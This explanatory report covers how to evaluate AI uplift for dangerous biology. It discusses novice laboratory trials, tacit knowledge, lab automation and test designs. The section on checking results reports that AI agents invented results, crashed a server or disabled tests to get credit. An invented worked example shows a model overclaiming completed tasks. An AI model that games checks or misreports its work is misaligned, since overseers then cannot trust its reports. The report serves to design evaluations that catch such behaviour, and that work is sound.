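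*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both studies, concludes that models are removing the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. This fits the headline results well, since novices became much more accurate at answering questions but barely better at finishing laboratory work. But laboratory work includes many decisions that a person could make at a desk, and these results don't show whether the participants failed at those or at the physical steps.

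### What the notebooks showed

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a closer analysis of the Active Site trial. They examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with models, beginning with a part of the cloning task that needed no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and decide how to join them. The sequences contained all the information they needed.

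The original trial counted a request for materials as correct if the right pieces were among those requested. Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those requests met this standard. Only 12 people then succeeded at cloning, which suggested that most of the failures happened during the lab work. But many participants had requested several pieces, so some may have used the wrong ones. The notebooks show which pieces people used in their last attempt.

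| Stage of the cloning task, model group | As the trial counted it | According to the notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces of DNA | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | Not counted separately | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate from the last stage counted | 21% | 41% |

About half of the people who requested materials therefore had no chance of succeeding in their last attempt, regardless of their manual skill. Among those who had a chance, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded, about twice the rate from the original count.

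The conversations suggest that so many went wrong because the models frequently gave incorrect advice and handled vague or poorly written questions badly. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, another senior author on the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often quickly give answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". An expert could have caught some of these errors by inspecting the sequences, but a novice had little reason to doubt them until the experiment failed, and even then could not easily tell whether the advice or their own pipetting was at fault.

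Rodriguez and colleagues describe the 41% as how high the success rate *could* be, because nobody can know whether the people with the wrong pieces or method would have failed at the bench anyway. The 29 people with a workable plan may also have been more careful or more able than the rest. If the other 31 who requested materials had all failed even with correct advice, the group's success rate would have stayed at 16%. If they had succeeded as often as the 29, it would have risen to about 32%, well above the internet group's 18%.

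The table also covers only the model group. Bad advice can explain why people with models failed, but explaining why they did no better than the internet group also requires knowing how often the internet group chose the wrong pieces. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but that finding relies on the same generous count. If the internet group made just as many mistakes without a model, the models neither helped nor hurt at this step.

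Even so, the reanalysis weakens the argument that novices failed mainly for lack of tacit knowledge. That argument matters beyond this trial because some people count on inexperience to prevent misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak consider inexperience a poor basis for security in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. Models ought to do well at tasks like choosing pieces of DNA from a list, and correcting a model's advice is much easier than giving thousands of people practice at the bench.

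### Better advice from newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and more reliably give good answers to poor questions. The researchers expect that future trials could find a larger benefit. A larger benefit seems likely for cloning, where so many people started with an unworkable plan. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan also failed, and the newer models would have to help with whatever stopped them.

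Even with better advice on cloning, the other tasks would have limited how many people finished. Fourteen people in the model group produced virus. If everyone in that group had completed cloning and nothing else had changed, at most 14 of 77, or 18%, would have finished the core tasks. That is well above the actual 5.2% but below the 27% that forecasters had expected. The figure could be higher if spending less time on failed cloning attempts had left people more time to produce virus.

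Another laboratory trial is needed to find out whether novices could use the better advice. As far as is known, nobody had published one with 2026 models by October 2026. The reanalysis, published in November, still treats such trials as future work.

These trials are slow to organise. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. Participants received GPT-5 only in the sixth week and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last, so the results mostly concern older models. In his post for METR, Righetti proposes running a trial every six months and using cheaper tests in between. Active Site also plans to repeat its trial, with the 2025 results as a baseline.

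## Whether hands-on skill can be written down or automated

The novice trial and its reanalysis did not settle why people failed at the bench. Bad advice explains some of the failures, and newer models give better advice. But some biologists and scholars of weapons programmes think even flawless advice would not be enough, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge that comes only with practice. A model might get around this by putting the skill into words after all, or by handing the work to a machine.

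### Building a laser from published papers

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge. He argued in the 1960s that science relies on learned practices and shared standards as well as explicit methods, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026). The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a similar point about markets in 1945, writing that buyers and sellers act on local knowledge they often can't fully express.

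Some of the best evidence comes from the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. Someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the skill spread to seven British laboratories. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people who changed jobs.

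In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins describes a detail that readers of articles missed. A laser's circuit diagram shows a wire connecting a large capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. People who worked from the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work. Those who had visited a working laser knew to build a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

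A visit could also reveal that a supposed requirement was unnecessary. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it could not do. Meanwhile, another laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape and a third used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation might have saved six months and £2,000.

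Not all of these failures show that words were inadequate. Some early articles left details out on purpose, because the writers wanted credit for the invention without helping their competitors. Callers could evidently learn some of the missing details by telephone, which carries only words. But researchers at one American laboratory planned to follow an unusually detailed later article, with scale drawings and part numbers, and still telephoned its writers before starting. After the call, they decided to use a different material for the electrodes. Collins does not claim that building the laser from publications was impossible.

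### Evidence from weapons programmes

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) similarly argue, from historical records and designers' recollections, that if design work stopped and no new generation of designers learned from the old one, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented nuclear weapons. Anyone who wanted them later would partly have to reinvent them. This would take extra time and effort but would still be possible, since the first designers had nobody to learn from either.

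In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what a nuclear programme needs besides hands-on skill, including fissile material, processing plants and institutions that can manage a huge project. When a programme fails, it is therefore hard to tell how much a lack of skill contributed.

Much of the equipment for making biological weapons also has ordinary uses and is on general sale. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who compiled an oral history of the American and Soviet programmes, argues that people wrongly conclude from this that the weapons are easy to make.

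*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, gives a Soviet anthrax weapon as one example. The Russian institute that designed the weapon sent extensive protocols and samples to a plant in Kazakhstan, which took five years to produce it. The plant's staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the protocol to the plant then took three additional years of experiments. The staff were professionals with state support, so the case is strong evidence that a good written procedure may not be enough. It is weaker evidence about an individual working in a laboratory, who would not have to get a factory running.

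The barrier may also have been shrinking long before chatbots. Revill and Jefferson (2014) argue in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* that information and communications technology had already partly eroded some kinds of tacit knowledge.

### Bodily skill, unwritten detail and team organisation

Much of the disagreement comes from how tacit knowledge is defined. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of it as knowledge that people have not formulated explicitly and perhaps cannot. A model might formulate the knowledge that people could have written down but haven't. Separating bodily skill, unwritten detail and team organisation helps, because a model may be able to supply one but not another.

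Bodily skill is the ability to make the right movement or notice the right sensation. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, gives the example of pipetting, or moving small volumes of liquid with a precise dropper. A protocol may call for gentle pipetting, but how gently depends on the molecule, the liquid and the pipette, and experienced people adjust their thumb pressure by feel. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts. A reader who has worked with DNA called this a slight exaggeration and said basic hand-eye coordination is enough for most solutions. The novice trial partly supports the reader, since about 80% of participants passed its liquid-measuring test.

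Unwritten detail is information that someone could write down but hasn't, like the length of the laser's wire. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) explains why people leave it out. They may want to keep a trick secret, or a journal may not have space for it. An expert may not realise that a beginner needs to hear something, and the beginner doesn't know to ask. Sometimes neither knows that a habit matters, and the beginner picks it up while they work together. Once researchers understand why the habit matters, they can write it down.

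Team organisation includes knowledge that no single member has. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observes that this knowledge tends to disappear when the group splits up. She also includes how an organisation arranges its work, which can help people learn from each other or stop them from doing so. Covert programmes often prevent this learning because they are trying to avoid detection.

Real skills can be a mixture. For about 20 years, a Moscow group reported that its sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, kept vibrating much longer than any measured in the West. The quality factor, which is higher when the vibration lasts longer, was up to 4 × 10⁸ in Moscow but no more than about 5 × 10⁷ elsewhere. A Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow in 1998 and hosted a Russian scientist for another week, but it measured a value above 10⁸ only after he visited again in 1999. A member of the team then repeated the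 measurement at Stanford without him. A few weeks beside an expert were enough to pass on the skill, though the learners were already experimental physicists.

### A bomb design that nobody built

People who doubt that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier can point to the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s. The Livermore Radiation Laboratory in California tested whether a few capable physicists with no background in nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified information, and three postdoctoral physicists did. The lab had picked them for their ignorance of the subject, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*.

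The experiment showed that people could get from open sources to a plausible design without learning from someone who had made one. This counts against the view that even the skill of design passes only from person to person. But the physicists did not have to obtain fissile material, manufacture parts or find out whether the parts worked together. The experiment therefore hardly tested bodily skill, and it required little more organisation than three colleagues normally need.

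In the terms used for AI tests, the output was at most a written procedure. The people who wrote it had years of training in physics, which had presumably given them a good deal of tacit knowledge, such as which approximations to trust. The result is therefore weak evidence about what an amateur could design and almost none about what one could build.

### Whether a model can put the skill into words

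In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that evaluators should stop relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They divide technical work into elements such as acquiring materials and performing procedures, and argue that a model can describe these elements in words. They judged that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance in conversation for producing a live virus.

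Brent and McKelvey's main human example is Anders Breivik, who built a bomb in Norway in 2011 without formal scientific training, using information from the internet. They consider his work more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* recounts that Breivik's notes show written instructions were not enough, because he also had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly solve unexpected problems.

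The case is good evidence that a determined person can learn a practical skill without a teacher, but its subject learned partly by trial and error, so it doesn't show that text can replace practice. It is also a single success, and attempts that people abandon rarely become case studies. Olvera describes an opposite case, though two cases can't show how often such attempts succeed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had an estimated $1 billion and a team of specialists, but when it sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop, it harmed nobody.

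The conversations with models have the same weakness as other written tests, because nobody followed the guidance in a laboratory. Brent and McKelvey's definition is also a problem, because it treats knowledge as no longer tacit once someone can express it in words. A model that puts a great deal into words therefore shows that what it expressed was not tacit, or no longer is, but something important may still be missing.

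SecureBio's warning against relying on inexperience is easier to defend than the post's title, which calls the barrier a myth. The notebooks from the novice trial support the warning, but they don't show that hands-on skill is unimportant.

The case for models is most convincing for details that written procedures leave out. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions, as the laser builders' contacts did by telephone, and recent models outscore virologists on questions taken from failed experiments. But every question on such a test has a written answer, so the test covers only knowledge that somebody has put into words. The user also has to know what to tell the chatbot, such as that the capacitor is on the bench.

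Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also objects that people without basic knowledge of a field can't tell whether a model's advice is right. The novice trial supports this for the models of 2025. The objection gets weaker as models make fewer mistakes, because a beginner has less need to check advice that is nearly always correct.

Her position is stronger for bodily skill. A model can describe a movement and may be able to spot a mistake in a photograph, but the person still has to practise. If most novices can learn a technique with a few weeks of practice, the need to practise can't be the main thing protecting the public, though other techniques may take much longer to learn.

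Team organisation is the hardest to judge, because Breivik worked alone and the novice trial tested individuals. A model could make a team less necessary by giving one person advice that would otherwise come from several specialists. The Belfer Center expects models to substitute for some knowledge that used to take people decades to gain. But a larger project would still need people who can coordinate physical work. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* calls the transition to the physical world "a significant pinch point".

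### Machines that carry out a model's instructions

Laboratory machines can carry out a model's instructions directly, so no person has to be taught the procedure. In 2023, researchers built an early example, Coscientist, around GPT-4. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes how Coscientist could search scientific literature and equipment documentation, run code, and control experiments. ChemCrow, another early system, gave a language model 18 chemistry tools and made selected compounds, but experts had designed the workflow.

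In December 2025, OpenAI reported a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard molecular cloning method and scientists tested them. In the 2026 protein project with Ginkgo, which also used GPT-5, the automated laboratory ran the experiments. *WetRobo* (2026), from the University of Tokyo, is a much smaller system in which a coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs, controls a single robot arm.

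| Project | Physical work | Measured result | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscientist | Liquid-handling robot | Instruments detected the products of two standard reactions | Moved sample plates between machines |
| GPT-5 and Red Queen Bio | Scientists, with a robot trying one stage | 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA | Nearly all the bench work |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Automated laboratory | 40% lower cost of producing a test protein, after about 36,000 different reaction mixtures | Handled reagents and helped improve protocols |
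| WetRobo | One robot arm | Completed a task with a bottle cap in two laboratories | Assembled the equipment and set the task |

Red Queen Bio's result shows that GPT-5 could improve a method when skilled people carried it out and reported what happened, but it is little evidence that the model could do the work without them. When a robot tried one stage, it reproduced the relative improvements but produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the scientists did. The scientists evidently did something that the instructions left out, perhaps in how they handled the cells.

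A better method can still make skill less important. Suppose a beginner's clumsiness loses 90% of the clones. With a method that produces 79 times as many clones, the beginner would still get about eight times as many as an expert using the old method. This assumes that clumsiness loses the same share of clones with both methods, which the project did not test. A better method also wouldn't help someone who started with the wrong DNA.

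### Where the skill goes when a machine takes over

A person can run a liquid-handling robot without a steady hand, but someone must first turn an instruction like "gently" into a speed, a height and a pause, and check that these settings work. Olvera notes that companies have automated systems that move liquid well, but that each new workflow needs expert calibration. The hands-on skill has moved from the person who runs the experiment to the people who set up the machine. Collins lists such "turnkey" methods among the ways a difficult procedure becomes routine.

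Automation can also force people to write down details they would otherwise leave out, because a machine needs a number where a person could use judgement. Anyone with the same equipment can then reuse the script, but that equipment is often specialised. *Pipette* (2026) finds that existing automated laboratories still depend largely on fixed instruments, preset scripts and task-specific workflows, which makes it hard for them to handle varied containers or respond to visible changes in a sample.

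Connecting a language model to a laboratory does not remove these limits. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a laboratory can be easy for an agent to control but capable of only a narrow range of movements, or dexterous but hard to connect to an agent.

The WetRobo experiment tested whether a robot's skill could transfer to another laboratory. One system, a neural network that turns images and instructions into movements, learned from demonstrations in Lab X and succeeded there, but failed in Lab Y. The coding agent looked at each set-up, adapted the program and succeeded in both labs without anyone training a new network. This is a small example of the local adaptation that took the Soviet plant years. But the task was simple, and the kit already contained a lot of human skill in its code for moving the arm and its recorded demonstrations by people.

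Other systems are designed to learn from their own practice. *LabEvolver* (2026) accumulates lessons from physical experiments without retraining the underlying model. If this works for a wide range of tasks, robots could acquire some tacit knowledge themselves, and copying it to another robot might be much easier than one person teaching another.

Machines also take over some of the work of organising a team, such as passing samples between stages and recording what happened to them. Staff still have to buy supplies, repair equipment and decide what to do when something unexpected happens. A customer who sends experiments to an automated laboratory may need none of these skills, but only because the laboratory's staff have them. GPT-5's results at Ginkgo therefore show what it could do with that equipment and staff.

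This dependence gives the staff a chance to refuse dangerous work. Olvera expects that no legitimate automated laboratory would turn DNA into a living pathogen for a customer, but acknowledges that this assumes proper regulation, which is not yet in place.

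## Test designs that separate describing from doing

Researchers had to go back to the notebooks from the novice trial to estimate how many people failed because they started with the wrong materials or method. An evaluator can avoid some of this work by planning from the start to score the description of a task and its performance separately. Medical schools have long done this, because a student who can explain how to examine a patient may still examine one badly.

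### How medicine tests doctors

Miller (1990), in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance*, distinguished four levels of assessment, which teachers usually draw as a pyramid.

| Level | What the examiner finds out | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Whether the student has learned the facts | Multiple-choice exam |
| Knows how | Whether the student can apply them to a patient described on paper | Written case |
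| Shows how | Whether the student can treat a patient under test conditions | Consultation with a trained actor |
| Does | What the doctor does in ordinary practice | Observation at work |

Miller's "knows how" is narrower than Ryle's, because a student can demonstrate it in writing. According to *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016), Miller held that no single method could assess all of medical practice and that each level needed its own method. He encouraged simulation for testing the third level, but assessment of the fourth was still largely unexplored, according to *Entrustment Decision Making* (2021).

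*Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* (Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues, 1991) tested whether the third level predicts the fourth. The researchers trained people to play patients with headache, diarrhoea, shoulder pain or diabetes, and sent them to family doctors in the Dutch province of Limburg. The doctors had agreed to such visits at least a year earlier but didn't know when to expect them, and none of them spotted a fake patient. Five months later, 34 of the doctors saw the same four cases at the medical school, played by different people. They were asked to do their best and had no time limit. After each consultation, the person playing the patient recorded what the doctor had done on a checklist based on national standards.

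| Total for the four consultations | In practice | Under test |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 54.7 | 81.8 |
| Obligatory actions | 37.1 (55% of the standard) | 49.1 (72%) |
| Superfluous actions | 9.1 | 20.3 |
| Time | 39 minutes | 56 minutes |

The doctors could evidently do more than they usually did, although many of the extra actions were unnecessary. The correlation between a doctor's totals in the test and in practice was −0.04, so the test did not predict which doctors would do the most in practice. With only 34 doctors, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.37 to 0.30.

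Rethans and colleagues did find a correlation of 0.45 between test and practice for a score that combines efficiency with time, and concluded that a test can predict practice if it takes both into account. But the correlation for time alone was 0.49, so the combined score may mostly show that doctors who are quick in the test are also quick in practice. The study included only practising doctors. People without medical training would presumably have done much worse in both settings, so the test might still separate doctors from laypeople.

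A dangerous capability is more like what the doctors could do at their best than what they did day to day. The Dutch results are therefore a reason not to rule out such a capability just because a model does poorly in everyday use.

### Explaining and performing the same task

An evaluator can have the same model explain a task and then perform it, as in the experiments with the button game and the rhyme scheme. Rethans and van Boven (1987), in *Simulated patients in general practice*, tested doctors in a similar way. They sent fake patients with symptoms of a urinary infection to 48 family doctors, then gave the same doctors the case in writing two months later. Overall scores were similar, but in a more detailed analysis the doctors did significantly better with the patients and listed more unnecessary actions on paper. A written test would therefore have slightly underestimated these doctors'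 ability, although it overestimated the ability of most of the language models.

Researchers need to compare the scores task by task, because equal averages can come from different sets of tasks. If a model explains 70 of 100 tasks correctly and performs 70 correctly, it may have succeeded at both on the same 70 tasks, or on as few as 40. Singh's results for GPT-5-mini probably included mismatches between the tasks it could explain and those it could perform.

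Evaluators should also test explanation and performance in separate sessions, because a model that has just written an explanation can use it as notes. To find out whether the notes help, they can add a third session in which the model sees its own explanation.

This design takes little extra work for harmless computer tasks, since it only doubles the number of runs and adds some grading. It can mislead if one half is graded more strictly than the other. For example, a grader who accepts vague explanations will create a gap even for a model that explains and performs equally well. For dangerous tasks, the evaluator cannot run the performance half without a stand-in.

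### Checking the result instead of the report

Agents sometimes invent results, so a test that asks an agent to move a website should base the score on the state of the servers. After the agent has lost access, a program can place a test order and look for it in the database. In a laboratory test, someone who doesn't know who prepared the sample can measure it with an instrument.

Someone has to write such a check for every task, and checks are easy to get wrong. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a search for cheating in old test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On one internal benchmark, agents were supposed to exploit a particular weakness in a server. In at least 4.8% of the logs, an agent got credit by crashing the server instead. The check correctly detected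 that the server was down, but a crash did not prove that the agent had exploited the weakness.

On two public benchmarks, Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in about 0.3% of logs, which is again a minimum. Cheating affects scores most when success is rare. If an agent cheated in 4.8% of runs, that would barely change its score if it succeeded 80% of the time, but could account for nearly all its successes if it succeeded 5% of the time.

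Some agents passed coding tasks by switching off part of the test, so the check should run from a copy that the agent can't edit. Hamin and Edelman also advise evaluators to read the transcripts, with help from an AI tool if there are too many. Even a good check covers only what its writer thought of, so an agent may still pass when its work has, for example, stopped the nightly invoices.

### Tasks that a model cannot have memorised

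A model can produce a confirmed result from memory. Memory may be enough for the real task if that task is equally well documented, but the result is weak evidence of how the model would cope without a tutorial. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, cites evidence that models did significantly worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems. The likely reason is that the original questions were in the training data.

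An agent with internet access can look up an answer it hasn't memorised. Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, and CAISI points out that competitors had posted solutions to many of them online. CAISI's agents looked for these write-ups, and also found a solution that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

One remedy is to invent a procedure. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) gives a model a new rule with one to three examples, follows it with 15 misleading turns of conversation, and then tests whether the model applies the rule correctly at the first attempt, to see whether it sticks to the rule or goes back to habits from its training. An evaluator should also run the test without the 15 turns, because a model that can follow the rule might be distracted by them.

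*A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (2025) tests whether a system can find a stored procedure that fits a new situation. For example, instructions for washing an apple and putting it in a cabinet should also help with washing a salt shaker and putting it in a drawer. Methods that did well in familiar situations did markedly worse in new ones, and some of the methods swapped places in the ranking. The test covers only finding the right procedure, so it doesn't show whether an agent could then carry it out.

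Planted errors also help, but only if the evaluator puts them in the environment rather than the instructions. Suppose the instructions for the website move say to change the public address before loading the database. A model can spot this mistake by comparing the instructions with tutorials it remembers. If the instructions are correct but the new server has a fault, such as a nearly full disk that the documentation describes as empty, the agent can't rely on memory as easily and has to notice the problem from what happens as it works.

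Specialists have to write these tasks, and publishing a task can make it a less reliable test of later models. NIST has launched a programme that keeps its test data hidden, initially for large models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. When part of a dangerous procedure is public, failure on unpublished tasks is poor evidence for ruling out a capability, because a real user can look up that part.

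### Taking help away step by step

An evaluator can find the point at which an agent starts to fail by giving it a lot of help and then removing that help a little at a time. In the website move, a technician might first supply the exact commands, then only a list of steps, then only the goal. The agent starts afresh each time so that it can't reuse what it learned when it had more help.

In *From Execution to Capability*, written procedures for scientific programming helped a larger model more than a smaller one. Uninformative procedures therefore can't fully explain the smaller model's trouble. That model apparently struggled to turn general instructions into working code. On one part of the test, a score fell when the model received the procedures, so evaluators shouldn't assume that more help always improves results.

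Testing five levels with 20 runs each takes 100 runs per model, which is practical on a computer but rarely in a laboratory. The results also depend on who wrote the help. A list of steps from a technician who knows about the invoice script may include the one fact that the agent would never have discovered.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator prepares 20 versions of the website move, with different operating systems, databases and faults. Each model explains all 20 moves in one set of sessions and attempts them in another. It attempts each move three times, once with only the goal, once with a list of steps and once with exact commands. A program checks the servers after each attempt. The table gives invented results out of 20. Claimed moves are those the model reported as successful when it had only the goal.

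| Model | Right explanations | Claimed moves | Confirmed, goal only | Confirmed, with steps | Confirmed, with commands | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 17 | 16 | 17 | 19 | It can do the whole job alone |
| B | 18 | 17 | 3 | 4 | 18 | It knows the steps but can't turn them into commands, and its reports are unreliable |
| C | 18 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 18 | It can carry out a plan but doesn't make or follow a good one unprompted |
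| D | 18 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | It can't operate the servers, or the test is broken |
| E | 5 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 18 | It can do the job but explains it badly |

A written test would rank the first four models equally and E far below them. An evaluator who relied on the agents' own reports would rate A and B equally, but the servers show that B completed only three moves. The runs with more help show that B and C failed for different reasons.

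An evaluator is most likely to underestimate Model C. The next step would be to give it its own explanations in place of the technician's list. If it then completes about 16 moves, it only needed to be told to plan first, and a slightly better scaffold would make it as capable as A. If it still completes three, its explanations must lack something that the technician included, and the grader didn't notice the omission.

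For model D, the evaluator should have a simple script enter the exact commands. If the script fails too, the fault is in the test.

Twenty versions are enough to distinguish 3 successes from 16, but far too few to distinguish 16 from 18. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate is about 3–38% with 3 successes and 56–94% with 16.

### Stand-in tasks and the argument they need

A stand-in task is useful only if success at it predicts success at the dangerous task, which is hard to show. A review of medical exams, *assessment of professional competence*, treats it as well established that "competence is specific, not generic". The Dutch doctors, for example, took 58 to 69% of the obligatory actions in practice for three of the complaints, but only 34% for diabetes. They explained that they would normally spread a diabetes check over several visits.

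An argument for using one task as a stand-in for another should compare the two step by step. Making yoghurt is a reasonable stand-in for the first hour of making cheese, since both involve heating milk and holding it at the right temperature. But it doesn't test whether someone can press a cheese or keep it in good condition for six months.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more formal method. They describe each task with 18 numbers, for qualities such as complexity, the expertise it needs and how easily others could detect it, and calculate the similarity S between two tasks. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to find out how similar two tasks must be before one predicts the other. The chance that a stand-in is valid would follow a curve:

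P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₀ − β₁S)).

In an example from Vaccaro and colleagues, a harmless protein task stands in for a biosecurity task, with a similarity of 0.78. With β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59, the formula gives an 88% chance that the stand-in is valid. They made up these values for illustration, and the values are very generous, since even a stand-in with no similarity would get a 68% chance of being valid. Both tasks also consist of writing a plan or protocol, so even a perfect match wouldn't show that anyone could carry out the plan or protocol.

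The standard for validity is also unclear. In the main text, a stand-in must explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks, but in the appendix, a correlation of 0.25 is enough, which explains about 6%. A deeper problem is that researchers can measure only harmless pairs, so someone still has to argue that the relationship holds for the dangerous task. The method would at least require evaluators to state which differences they considered.

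### Trials that log every step

Randomly assigning people to work with or without a model is the best way to measure what the model adds, because the two groups should otherwise be alike on average. The organisers should log each step in both groups, including which materials people used as well as which they requested, because the final result alone doesn't show where people got stuck. When they compare a late step, they should count everyone assigned to each group, including those who never reached it, since a helpful model may help weaker participants get that far.

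Trials with rare successes need many people. Suppose 6.6% of novices finish a task without a model, as in the 153-person trial, and the organisers want to detect a doubling to 13.2%. A standard approximation for the number of people in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. The value z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Then

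n = 2.487² × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 250.

With 250 people in each group, the organisers would expect about 17 successes without the model and 33 with it. With 77 in each group, they would expect about 5 and 10, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. The table uses the same formula for other doublings.

| Success rates to tell apart | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
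|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 1,820 | 3,190 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% | 250 | 438 |
| 20% and 40% | 62 | 108 |
| 30% and 60% | 31 | 54 |

More people complete the early steps than the final one, so the early steps give much clearer results, though an improvement in an early step may not carry through to the final one. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people. At that rate, a trial with 500 people would cost about $6.2 million.

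Most earlier studies were much smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine sets of results, four of which don't give a sample size. Among the others, the studies that compared separate groups had at most 25 people or six teams in each. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They also suggest planning for the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold improvement. With a baseline of 6.6%, detecting that improvement takes about 44 people per group, but a trial of that size would have only about a 27% chance of detecting a doubling.

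They also object to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. Organisers should instead set a limit in advance and check whether the whole range of plausible effects lies below it. In the 153-person trial, the estimated multiplier for a typical task had an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This would support a claim that the average effect was less than fivefold, but not less than twofold.

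### Checking whether a cheap test predicts an expensive one

If a cheap test reliably predicted the result of an expensive one, evaluators could use the cheap test on every new model and save the expensive one for doubtful cases. To find out whether it does, they have to score many models on both. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting an equation that estimates uplift from several benchmark scores, and running a new human trial whenever the estimate passes a set threshold.

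The main obstacle is that too few models have been tested. One series of uplift results in their list covers three models, with ratios of 1.32, 1.82 and 1.97. An equation with a constant and two benchmarks can fit three points perfectly, whatever the benchmarks measure. Twenty trials as expensive as Active Site's would cost $38 million. The method is much more practical for agents. AISI estimates that ten long runs on a cyber range cost $850, so giving 20 models ten runs each would cost about $17,000.

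A high correlation can also be misleading, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Scores on a virology quiz might predict laboratory planning very well, but so might scores on school maths. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standards from psychology that address this. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should distinguish them from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The simplest model of this kind treats each score as

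score = constant + weight × hidden ability + error,

and estimates the hidden ability from several tests together. If the virology quiz predicts laboratory planning no better than the maths test does, it adds nothing specific to biology.

The evaluator should fit the equation on older models and check how well it predicts the results of newer ones. Mixing weak models from 2023 with strong ones from 2026 will usually produce a high correlation, even if the proxy test can't rank the current models. The Dutch exam may likewise have been unable to rank practising doctors.

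The measure of doing also has to be independent of the measure of describing. Jayaweera, Potts and colleagues (2018), in *The GP tests of competence assessment*, compared the exam scores of 153 British family doctors with decisions about their fitness to practise. The doctors took the exams as part of the investigations that led to those decisions, so the scores may have influenced the decisions. A correlation between the two would therefore be weaker evidence about how the doctors treated patients.

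CAISI still lists the main question as open. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman ask how well pre-release tests predict what a model does after release, and how to measure whether AI helps people with realistic laboratory work.

### Published guidance on valid tests

Most official guidance concerns automated benchmarks. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026, covering how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. CAISI acknowledges that such tests can't meet every aim of an evaluation. A separate NIST publication uses results from 22 leading models to show that a more detailed statistical method can often measure the uncertainty in a benchmark score more precisely. This helps with random error, but it doesn't show whether a model that scores well on writing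 protocols can carry them out.

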